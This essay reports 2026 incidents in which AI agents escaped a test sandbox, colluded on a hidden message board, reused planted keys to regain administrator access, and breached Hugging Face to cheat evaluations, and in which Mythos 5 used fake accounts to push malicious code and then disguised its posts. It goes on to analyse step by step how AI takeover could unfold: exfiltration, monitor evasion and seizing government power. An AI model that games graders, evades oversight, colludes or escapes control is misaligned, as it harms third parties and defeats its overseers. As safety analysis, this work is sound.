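OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that ask an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes the test's makers, who reported that the best model they tested solved 157 of the tasks. One of OpenAI's models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the attacking. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off the safeguards that its customers' versions have. It ran the agents in an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet.

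According to OpenAI's technical report, the tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks, and they looked for the answers elsewhere. They left notes for one another on an internal server meant for distributing software, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the 198. On July 8 and 9, agents used flaws in that server to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions. One agent found 14 users' login credentials already exposed online and posted them for the others.

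The break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. Within 13 hours of taking control of the first server, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They downloaded four private collections of source code, more credentials and some private data, part of which they copied to public pages. In an independent review, METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had cooperated through the message board and that 700 of them took part in the attack, according to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

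Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on July 20, after an alert about its systems, and blocked the test from running. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model. ITPro reports that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials at Hugging Face. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected, but it paused some of its work and delayed the release of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

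### What took skill and what OpenAI made easy

OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, so reaching it took skill. The agents found flaws that nobody had reported, wrote working attacks and built on one another's discoveries.

People also made the attack easier. Hugging Face users had left credentials where anyone could find them, and OpenAI had given many agents the same login to its software server. OpenAI also missed several warnings. On June 27 an alert led staff to the message board, and they let the test continue. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the server, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator rights to it. OpenAI took the server offline and fixed the problems it had found. It restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had built a new message board.

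In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding the missing safeguards of ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to break into other systems during the test more than a hundredfold. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Instructions rely on the model's cooperation, so they would offer little protection against a model set on taking control. A reviewer that can block actions doesn't need that cooperation, but the model might be able to fool it.

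The research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, so size doesn't explain why it did most of the attacking. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work in teams, and some of the training had accidentally rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into where the original was stored and copied it. The automatic grader rewarded the copy, which made similar behaviour more likely. Compute still mattered, because agents with more thinking time were more likely to join the message board. As in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, many copies could also share whatever one of them found.

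### AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a challenge in which agents had to get into a simulated network, for example to find a protected piece of data. AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

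In the most serious case, Mythos 5 looked up the people who maintained a public software project, submitted malicious code to it and used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files directly to people. One member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage.

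On July 28, three days after this behaviour began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

AISI partly blames its own test. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents also went outside the test's limits in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

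Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledged that the model had gone beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations, but noted that the safeguards in Anthropic's generally released models were switched off during the test. Anthropic had already investigated other such incidents and found that Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was willing to do harm while narrowly pursuing a task. In one incident, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public library that supplies most Python software.

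### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 might be excused if it believed the maintainer was a character in the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They restarted the model from a summary of its work, at the point just before it submitted the malicious code, and used a simulator in place of the internet. They then added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

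When asked directly after about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 edits, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI program because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers found no cases where it gave equally bad reasons for treating the maintainer as real. They call this motivated reasoning and think the model probably reasoned this way to get the task done. Such reasoning also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads it finds an innocent explanation.

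Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

Mythos 5.1, which came after Mythos 5, almost never attacked, so newer models aren't necessarily more aggressive. But newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their behaviour. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently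 credit training. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated and might behave differently on the real internet.

The models' reasons for stopping may matter more than the rates. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when they met or expected practical obstacles, while the other five mostly held back because they judged an attack harmful or out of bounds. GPT-5.5's score of zero is therefore not very reassuring, because a more capable model with the same attitude might get past those obstacles.

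### What the agents gained

Several of the things an AI would need to take control are missing from both incidents.

| | Hugging Face attack | AISI test |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Administrator-level access, private code and data | Accounts on public websites, but no way into the project |
| Money | None reported | None reported |
| Computers | Code running on 41 company servers | None reported beyond the test machines |
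| Lasting presence | Accounts and keys inside OpenAI, until staff removed them | Accounts and notes that later agents reused |
| Human allies | None reported | None; the maintainer refused |

The agents came closer to a lasting presence than the short break-in suggests. On July 19, six days after the Hugging Face intrusion, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left on the company's software server and used them to regain administrator rights. OpenAI's staff then removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. No single agent had to keep running, because each could leave something useful for the next. AISI saw the same thing on a smaller scale, when one agent left public offers to collaborate and later agents used its accounts.

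The agents were thus much better at cooperating with one another than at persuading people. They also depended on their operators' chips throughout, so OpenAI and AISI could end the runs once they knew something was wrong.

### An early warning, or a long way from control

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) presents the attack as a warning. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorization, and expects criminals to use such groups deliberately. The agents gained administrator-level access to another company's systems as a side effect of trying to cheat on a test. A system that was seeking power could choose more valuable targets and keep what it took. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

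Models have also become better at hacking since July. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

The other reading is that, even after a successful break-in, an AI would still have much to do before it could take control of the world. People recovered from the incidents by familiar means, such as replacing credentials, rebuilding machines and refusing suspicious code. Frank Teruel of the security company Arkose Labs told Axios that hackers would probably spend the next few months using agents to make existing operations cheaper and faster, not to try new techniques. Such attacks could do great damage without bringing anyone closer to running a country. In Christiano's takeover scenario, AI systems already do much of the world's work, but in July 2026 people still ran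 the data centres and could turn the agents off.

The first reading is more convincing about hacking, and the second is more convincing about everything else a takeover needs. The agents were trying to get test answers, so their failure to acquire money is little evidence of whether they could have. Mythos 5 did try to persuade the maintainer, so its failure there is better evidence, though one refusal can't show how a thousand other maintainers would have responded.

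The speed of the human response is also less reassuring than it seems. OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes tried to deceive automatic graders, but little evidence that they had tried to thwart human reviewers. Even so, the company took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible.

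## Christiano's takeover scenario, step by step

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get test answers, and OpenAI had shut them down by the end of the month. In November 2026, Paul Christiano described how a similar loss of control inside an AI company could lead to far more capable agents overthrowing the US government. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests, and used to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, though he says he speaks as a private citizen.

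### How likely he thinks it is

Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto and then a long interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). In the lectures, as Wells reports in *Driverless* (2026), he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He used "takeover" to mean a world in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, much as humans do now. Even a US president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

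| Event | Period | Condition | His estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Takeover | One year | Developers go at full speed | Significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence | One year | Nobody slows down | About one in three |
| Takeover | Three years | Development goes as fast as possible | About one in two |

The three-year figure comes from the lectures and the rest from the interview. Christiano uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that is much better than people at almost everything. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the chance of a takeover in a year at full speed can't be higher than one in three. Christiano puts the chance of a takeover well above 10%, so he must think that a superintelligence built in such a hurry would take over more than 30% of the time.

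These are personal judgements, and they have changed quickly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, and to METR's finding about Anthropic. Both are evidence about how fast AI is improving at research, but neither involves beating human opponents, so the later steps of his scenario rest much more on argument than the first does.

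### Automated research

Häggström (2026) retells the scenario in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. AI research speeds itself up, and a rogue swarm of agents gains effective control of the company that built it. The swarm copies itself outside the company, and billions of superhuman copies take over the infrastructure of the internet. Then they overthrow the government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months, though he stresses that the timing is very uncertain.

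Christiano's scenario is indirect because it doesn't require today's models to be able to overthrow anyone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that his main short-term worry is automating AI development, which rapidly increases the quantity and quality of the labour going into it.

Most of what this step needs comes from scale. Larger training runs made models good enough to help with research, and more chips let companies run more of them. The rest comes from people, who choose the goals, pay for the experiments and give the agents permission to run them. Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on how quickly discoveries get harder, which nobody outside the companies can measure well. If it fades, AI systems might still become able to take over, but governments would have years to prepare instead of months.

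### Losing control inside the company

For this step to happen, the agents need goals that conflict with their developers' goals and enough access to act on them. More capable models don't necessarily disobey their developers.

Christiano expects the first to be hard to prevent. According to Patel, he thinks fixing flawed rewards and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Combining approaches might improve the odds. If three independent approaches each had a 30% chance of working, there would be a 66% chance that at least one worked. The current approaches probably aren't independent, though, because a model able to deceive one kind of check may be able to deceive the others. The companies hope that AI systems automating research will find a better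 solution, but that means relying on the systems whose goals are in doubt.

Testing may not reveal the problem in time. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano says that AI systems can recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator seems to be looking for.

Access is easier to get because the company provides it. An agent that does AI research has to read code, start training runs and edit the data that shapes the next model. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, says that as people hand over more work, a rogue swarm could come to control both the company's operations and the development of future AI (quoted in Steckler, 2026, *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*).

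Human error also makes a takeover easier. Christiano told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin reports that they reached internal messages or shared code, with enough access to copy most of the companies' algorithmic work. AI agents already working inside the companies would find this even easier.

People could interrupt this step more easily than any later one. Staff can still shut the agents down and reserve important decisions, such as what goes into the next training run, for people. But every such limit slows research, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to loosen it, which would benefit the agents even if they gained no new abilities.

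### Spreading to other computers

A single decision to cut the power could shut down a swarm that runs only in its owner's data centres. Copies running elsewhere would make the swarm much harder to remove, but they would need chips.

A large model doesn't fit on ordinary computers. Suppose it has two trillion parameters, each stored in one byte. The weights alone would then fill 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Millions of hacked home computers couldn't run such a model together at a useful speed, because they exchange data far too slowly. The swarm would have to rent or break into data centres, where owners keep track of their chips and electricity. For years, better methods have reduced the size of model needed for a given ability, and if this continues, hiding would become easier.

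Running a trained model requires much less communication between chips than training a new one, so escaped copies might survive in scattered places but be unable to build a successor. The copies that stayed inside the company would have the chips, the experiments and the staff's trust. If the copies already control the company, the main benefit of escaping is that some would survive a shutdown.

Scaling up gives a model the hacking skill for this step, but other people own the chips. Some of those people might also spread the model themselves. Christiano worries that a rival state will steal a very powerful model, or the methods for building one, because the companies' security is too weak to stop it. The US might then conclude that further development is unsafe only after the technology has left the country. Gibbs reports that Christiano considers this one of the most likely routes to a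 very bad outcome. American companies and courts could not switch off copies that another government was running on its own chips.

He therefore wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks will take months at least, possibly 6 to 12 months. He admits that few people share this view.

### Overthrowing a government

The last step requires force or the cooperation of people who have it. Christiano's lectures, as Gibbs reports them, focus on cooperation. An AI system opposing a government could recruit human allies, set people with conflicting goals against one another, and spread confusion. If the government took drastic steps to shut AI down, ordinary people might not know whether AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or technology companies were abusing the technology.

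Small groups of human plotters have used confusion to overthrow governments, persuading soldiers and officials that resistance was already pointless, so that most of the army never fought. But those plotters usually held military rank, commanded some troops or had friends who did. An AI system would need such people on its side or would have to impersonate them convincingly for long enough.

In Cotra's version, governments and militaries may by then depend fully on AI systems, which would let a swarm seize what she calls hard power. People would have put the AI in the chain of command themselves, which makes this step far more plausible. It also delays the step, because armies take years to buy and trust new equipment, and a 6-to-12-month scenario leaves little time for that.

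Steckler doubts that hacks and escapes by AI agents are precursors of a military overthrow, and argues that seizing hard power is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is more worried about poorly controlled AI in today's armed forces, which could do great damage without taking over anything. He says many of the same remedies would address both risks, and that officials will accept them more readily if nobody presents them as protection against a robot coup.

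Overthrowing one government also wouldn't give an AI system control of the world. Other nuclear-armed states would still have their weapons, and they would have a strong reason to cooperate against an AI system that had just seized Washington. Control of the US military would be a huge advantage, but only if soldiers, technicians and suppliers kept doing their jobs.

### The argument from numbers

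Billions of copies might seem to solve many of these difficulties. The classic case for this is Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which argues that AI systems wouldn't have to be smarter than people to win. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same amount of compute to run several hundred million copies for a year. If the copies had a modest amount of property where they were safe from shutdown, they could earn money, recruit allies, develop weapons and break into computers worldwide.

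The same sum works with 2026 hardware. Suppose a developer has enough chips to perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which is about what the largest recent training runs needed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the chips perform

10²⁷ / (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second

Many large models use only part of their network for each token, and the parameters in use are called active parameters. Each one costs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. A copy with 200 billion active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second therefore needs

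2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 50 = 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second

Dividing the first figure by the second gives 5.8 million copies. Patel compared the 130 billion tokens behind the Navier–Stokes proof to 4,000 years of one person's thinking, or about 32.5 million tokens a year. A copy writing 50 tokens a second around the clock would produce that many in seven and a half days. On this conversion, the 5.8 million copies would do as much thinking as 280 million people, which is close to Karnofsky's figure.

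Several things could make the real number much smaller. Chips usually run at a lower share of their top speed when a model is generating text than when it is being trained, because they spend more time fetching data from memory. Each copy also needs memory for its notes and context. If these limits cut the number by a factor of five, about 1.2 million copies would remain. The developer's customers and experiments would also be using many of the same chips. Häggström's billions would be harder to reach, since even one billion copies would take about 170 times the hardware in this example, or a far more efficient model.

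The calculation also counts tokens, which are a poor measure of what the copies can do. If a model can't work out how a general will react, millions of copies of it may all make the same mistake. Toby Ord's estimate for teams of agents implies that, on a single problem, the whole population would be worth between 1,700 and 53,000 times one agent's thinking, though this extrapolates far beyond the small teams it is based on. These limits would matter less for separate jobs. Millions of copies could run millions of different frauds or conversations at once, and few human organisations have that many staff.

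Being equivalent to 280 million workers also wouldn't give the copies bodies, factories or legal rights. They depend on a few buildings where people maintain the electricity and cooling. Rival governments would probably notice a company with that much labor, and might treat it as a threat long before the copies rebelled.

Christiano doubted in 2014 that a thousandfold rise in productivity would be enough, but he was assuming a billion-dollar budget. Anthropic alone now spends almost $10 billion a quarter on computing. A thousandfold rise on $40 billion a year would be worth $40 trillion a year, or about a third of world output. Much of that value couldn't be realized, because speeding up a company's thinking a thousandfold wouldn't give it a thousand times as much steel.

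### From the data centre to the physical world

Christiano thinks the need for steel and factories is less of an obstacle than it looks. According to Patel, he argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He also expects superintelligence to learn well from real-world experience once it gets some.

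A robot that works in a simulation may fail in a real kitchen because the floor is more slippery or the light is different. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap. Developers can vary the simulation so widely that the real world resembles one more variation, or they can build a system that needs little real practice. LeCun's former team at Meta took the second approach with V-JEPA 2, which learned mostly from internet video and could then move cups in unfamiliar laboratories. Much of the learning can evidently happen in a data centre, though a takeover would require far more than this robot could do.

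Where robots fall short, an AI system could hire people to build, carry and repair things, though it would then depend on them.

New technology takes a long time to develop, even for large organisations with many clever engineers. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to get from its first design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. If a third of a 15-year project goes on thinking and the rest on building and testing, instant thinking would still leave ten years. Believers in fast progress reply that better thinking also makes many tests unnecessary. If two-thirds of the building and testing were avoidable, the ten years would shrink to a little over three. Believers also argue that an AI system could consider many technologies and would need only one that it could develop quickly. One such believer guessed that getting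 from human-level AI to swarms of microscopic robots would take between a day and five years, a range that includes both a sudden takeover and a slow one.

Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on the computer science but only two or three vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, thinks their writers treat the physical world as something a clever enough mind can hack. Moving the material for a machine civilisation around the world takes a long time, and so does preparing attacks on every continent, and somebody would probably notice the preparations.

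Kaveh's argument is about extinction, and taking control may require less. An AI system that still relied on human workers would have a strong reason to keep them alive. If the people who run the power stations and repair the lines stopped working, much of the electricity grid would probably fail within days or weeks, and the data centres would shut down. Steven Byrnes has argued that an AI system could survive even the grid's collapse by using salvaged chips, solar panels and a few robots able to build more robots. His critics answer that today's robots wear out and depend on parts from a working industrial economy. They accept that machines could eventually replace that economy, but expect this to take months or years, during which people could respond.

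The hardest part to predict is how well people would respond. Kaveh objects to treating the world as a chessboard, where you can be sure a much stronger player will beat you even if you can't predict how. Even in chess, a much stronger player who starts with only a king will lose. An AI system would start with whatever money, access and allies it had gathered, and would face opponents with armies. But unlike chess players, governments, companies and the public in Christiano's scenario might spend the important weeks arguing about who their opponent is.

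### Whether ability brings power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop the chess point into a general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think people confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern humans have much the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, but are far more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. People can use AI as another such tool.

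Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and changing how organisations work. Changing organisations can take decades. Factory owners had electric motors for about 40 years before productivity rose much, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow AI most where mistakes are dangerous. They think companies will give a system important jobs only after it has done well in minor ones, and will limit what it can access and monitor what it does. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

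The events of 2026 partly fit this account. Mythos 5 failed to win over the software maintainer, and people contained both July incidents with ordinary security measures. But OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face without anyone giving it to them. Adoption has also been very fast inside AI companies, where Christiano's scenario begins. Within six months, Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks. Slow adoption by hospitals and armies doesn't protect anyone in the early steps, when an AI company can automate itself quickly, but it offers more protection at the last step.

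According to an older critique of takeover stories, written in reply to Cotra, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, more thinking may not bring more knowledge. Researchers publish over a hundred times as many articles a year as about seventy years ago, yet science and the economy haven't obviously sped up. Institutions, instruments and data seem to limit progress as much as thinking does. Defenders of the takeover stories accept that more thinking isn't enough by itself, but doubt that it matters so little. They expect ideas to build up much faster among AI systems that think and communicate at many times human speed. The article count is also a poor measure, since many articles add little. Anthropic's faster progress is better evidence for their view, though it comes from a field where most experiments run on computers.

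Another objection in the same critique is that an AI system probably couldn't command loyalty. Napoleon and Genghis Khan led people through personal presence and a record of victories. A system that relied on bribes would have to keep its money where governments couldn't freeze it, and one that ruled through a human front man would depend on him. Defenders point out that advisers have often governed through a nominal ruler, and that some people are already closely attached to chatbots.

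Byrnes offers the precedent of Stalin, who became a dictator without superhuman intelligence even though plenty of people had reason to stop him. But Stalin began with the powerful post of General Secretary of the Communist Party, which let him promote loyal officials, and he spent years making and breaking alliances. His rise suggests that able people gain power fastest when they already hold a position inside an institution. AI systems now hold something like such positions inside the companies that build them, though not yet inside governments. So Narayanan and Kapoor are right that intelligence doesn't bring power by itself, but their conclusion depends on people continuing to be careful about the positions they give to AI.

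### Handing power over bit by bit

People may give AI those positions without any attack. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of this work, people lose influence even if no AI system rebels.

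Each decision along the way can look sensible. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper and better AI may outcompete its rivals, which then have to do the same. A government that collects most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, just as some states that live on oil revenue neglect theirs. Automated weapons might carry out an order to fire on a crowd, which human soldiers can refuse. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying for laws that suit them.

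Military targeting gives a small and disputed example. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) covers Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help choose targets. In the 2026 war with Iran, it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

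If Amodei is right, AI controlled nothing in Iran. Kulveit and colleagues worry about how much a human decision still matters once a military relies on such speed. In 24 hours, a hundred officers could give each of 1,000 targets more than two hours of attention, while five officers could give each about seven minutes. Commanders choose how many officers to assign, and they have a reason to assign fewer if an enemy has a faster system.

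Gradual disempowerment requires less of AI than Christiano's scenario. The systems have to be cheap and good enough that people prefer them, and scaling has been making AI cheaper and better for years. They don't need secret goals, escaped copies or a plan for beating an army. People provide the access and legal authority, and pay for the robots and data centres.

It may be easier to stop, however. Voters and owners keep their power for most of the process, and they can see jobs and decisions passing to machines. A country could require people to make certain decisions, or share out the profits of automation so that citizens keep some economic influence. Obedient AI could help people understand what they were giving up. But a country that limits itself may fall behind one that doesn't, so the most effective limits would have to apply to rivals as well.

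It's also unclear who would be in control at the end. If AI systems still carried out their owners' orders, a few owners would rule through them. Baum's definition of a world under AI control would apply only once the future depended mainly on what the systems did and nobody could switch them off. People could reach that point without noticing if the food supply came to depend on the systems, so that nobody could turn them off without cutting off food.

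## Measurements that would tell the views apart

A sudden takeover and a gradual one would both need AI that can carry out long, complicated jobs without help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 20, 2026) reported new tests of this ability. On tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On tasks that call for judgement, models are improving but still do poorly. Believers in scaling and sceptics can both find support in these results, so it helps to work out which results would count against each view.

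### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and times them. It has each model attempt the same tasks several times, and then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which p is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that h measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

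A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used to define it. If b is 0.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% success reaches 80% success only on tasks of up to about 2.7 hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

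METR times people who are new to the task. Employees who already know a project would often be faster, so a 27-hour task may take them much less than 27 hours.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. If that continued, horizons would reach 270 hours by November 2027, which is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, and 2,700 hours a year later. The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. Timings are least reliable for long tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the set of tasks METR used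 before November, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

Tenfold increases in time horizon also don't all represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. METR puts GPT-4's time horizon at under four minutes and Claude Sonnet 3.7's at about an hour, so much of the progress between those two models was in the range where longer tasks are little harder. Growth since then has been on tasks that do get steadily harder, and it hasn't slowed down, which makes it better evidence of growing ability than the earlier growth.

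### Work that needs judgement

METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, which its researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Models did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments.

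Designing a test is a small research project, and much of the work is deciding what to measure. Mythos 5 had trouble with this in June. METR (2026) gave the model 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This is a problem for the indirect route, because a model that can't tell which results matter might find a missing ingredient and not notice.

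Researchers could test this skill more directly by giving models pairs of research proposals, asking which proposal in each pair is better, and comparing the answers with experts' choices. If new models kept improving at mathematics and coding but not on this test, that would suggest that their gains don't carry over to judging research.

The test would have to be large. With 100 pairs, a model that guessed every time would still score 60% or more about one time in 35, so a score slightly above half would be weak evidence that a model wasn't guessing.

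### Why much of the evidence changes nothing

A result favours one view over another only if it was more likely on the first view than on the second. Bayes' rule says by how much. Let S be the claim that scaling known methods will lead to AI able to take control, either directly or through automated research. Let M be the claim that people will first have to supply something new. After an observation E, the probability of S is

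P(S | E) = P(E | S) P(S) / [P(E | S) P(S) + P(E | M) P(M)]

where P(E | S) is how likely E was if S is true. Take someone who thinks S and M equally likely. If E had an 80% chance under S and a 40% chance under M, the sum is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), and the probability of S rises to 67%. If E had an 80% chance under both, it stays at 50%, however impressive E is.

A failed prediction can change the probability of S more than a successful one. If E doesn't happen, the same person compares the 20% chance of that outcome if S is true with the 60% chance if S is false, and the probability of S drops to 25%.

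Treating several results as independent evidence can overstate the case for S. Three independent observations, each twice as likely if S is true, would raise the probability of S from 50% to 89%. But if all three are new records in mathematics and coding that come from better reinforcement learning on checkable problems, anyone who has seen the first would expect the other two, so they add very little evidence.

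Most of the evidence that people cite in this dispute does badly by this standard.

| Observation | Why a believer in scaling expects it | Why a sceptic can expect it too |
|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs lower prediction error | The trend has held for years | Better prediction may still leave out planning or learning from experience |
| Time horizons double on checkable tasks | More compute for training and thinking | Reinforcement learning works best where a program can give the reward |
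| Agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem | Scaled models can do original work | People chose the problem, and Lean could check the answer |
| Agents break into company servers | Ability brings access | An agent can tell whether a break-in worked |
| Models judge research poorly | Judgement is improving from a low start | Judgement needs something that training doesn't supply |

The table lists only the views sceptics can still hold, so it leaves out their failed predictions. Anyone who said in 2023 that language models could never reason through a long problem should have changed their mind. LeCun's calculation about accumulating errors implied that kind of limit, and the prediction failed. Most sceptics whose views survived had, like Sutton, objected to how models learn without setting a limit on what models could do.

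The speed of progress doesn't tell the views apart well either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress. But Todd credits the gains to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and software for agents, and the acceleration that Epoch AI found came with reasoning models, which needed a new kind of training as well as more compute.

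### Changing one thing at a time

To test the effect of scale alone, a company could train models with the same method at 10²⁵, 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The models would then play strategy and negotiation games that were not in their training data, against people who adapt their play. If the direct route works, scores should keep rising with compute and show no sign of levelling off below good human players. If strategy needs something besides scale, scores should flatten even as prediction error keeps falling.

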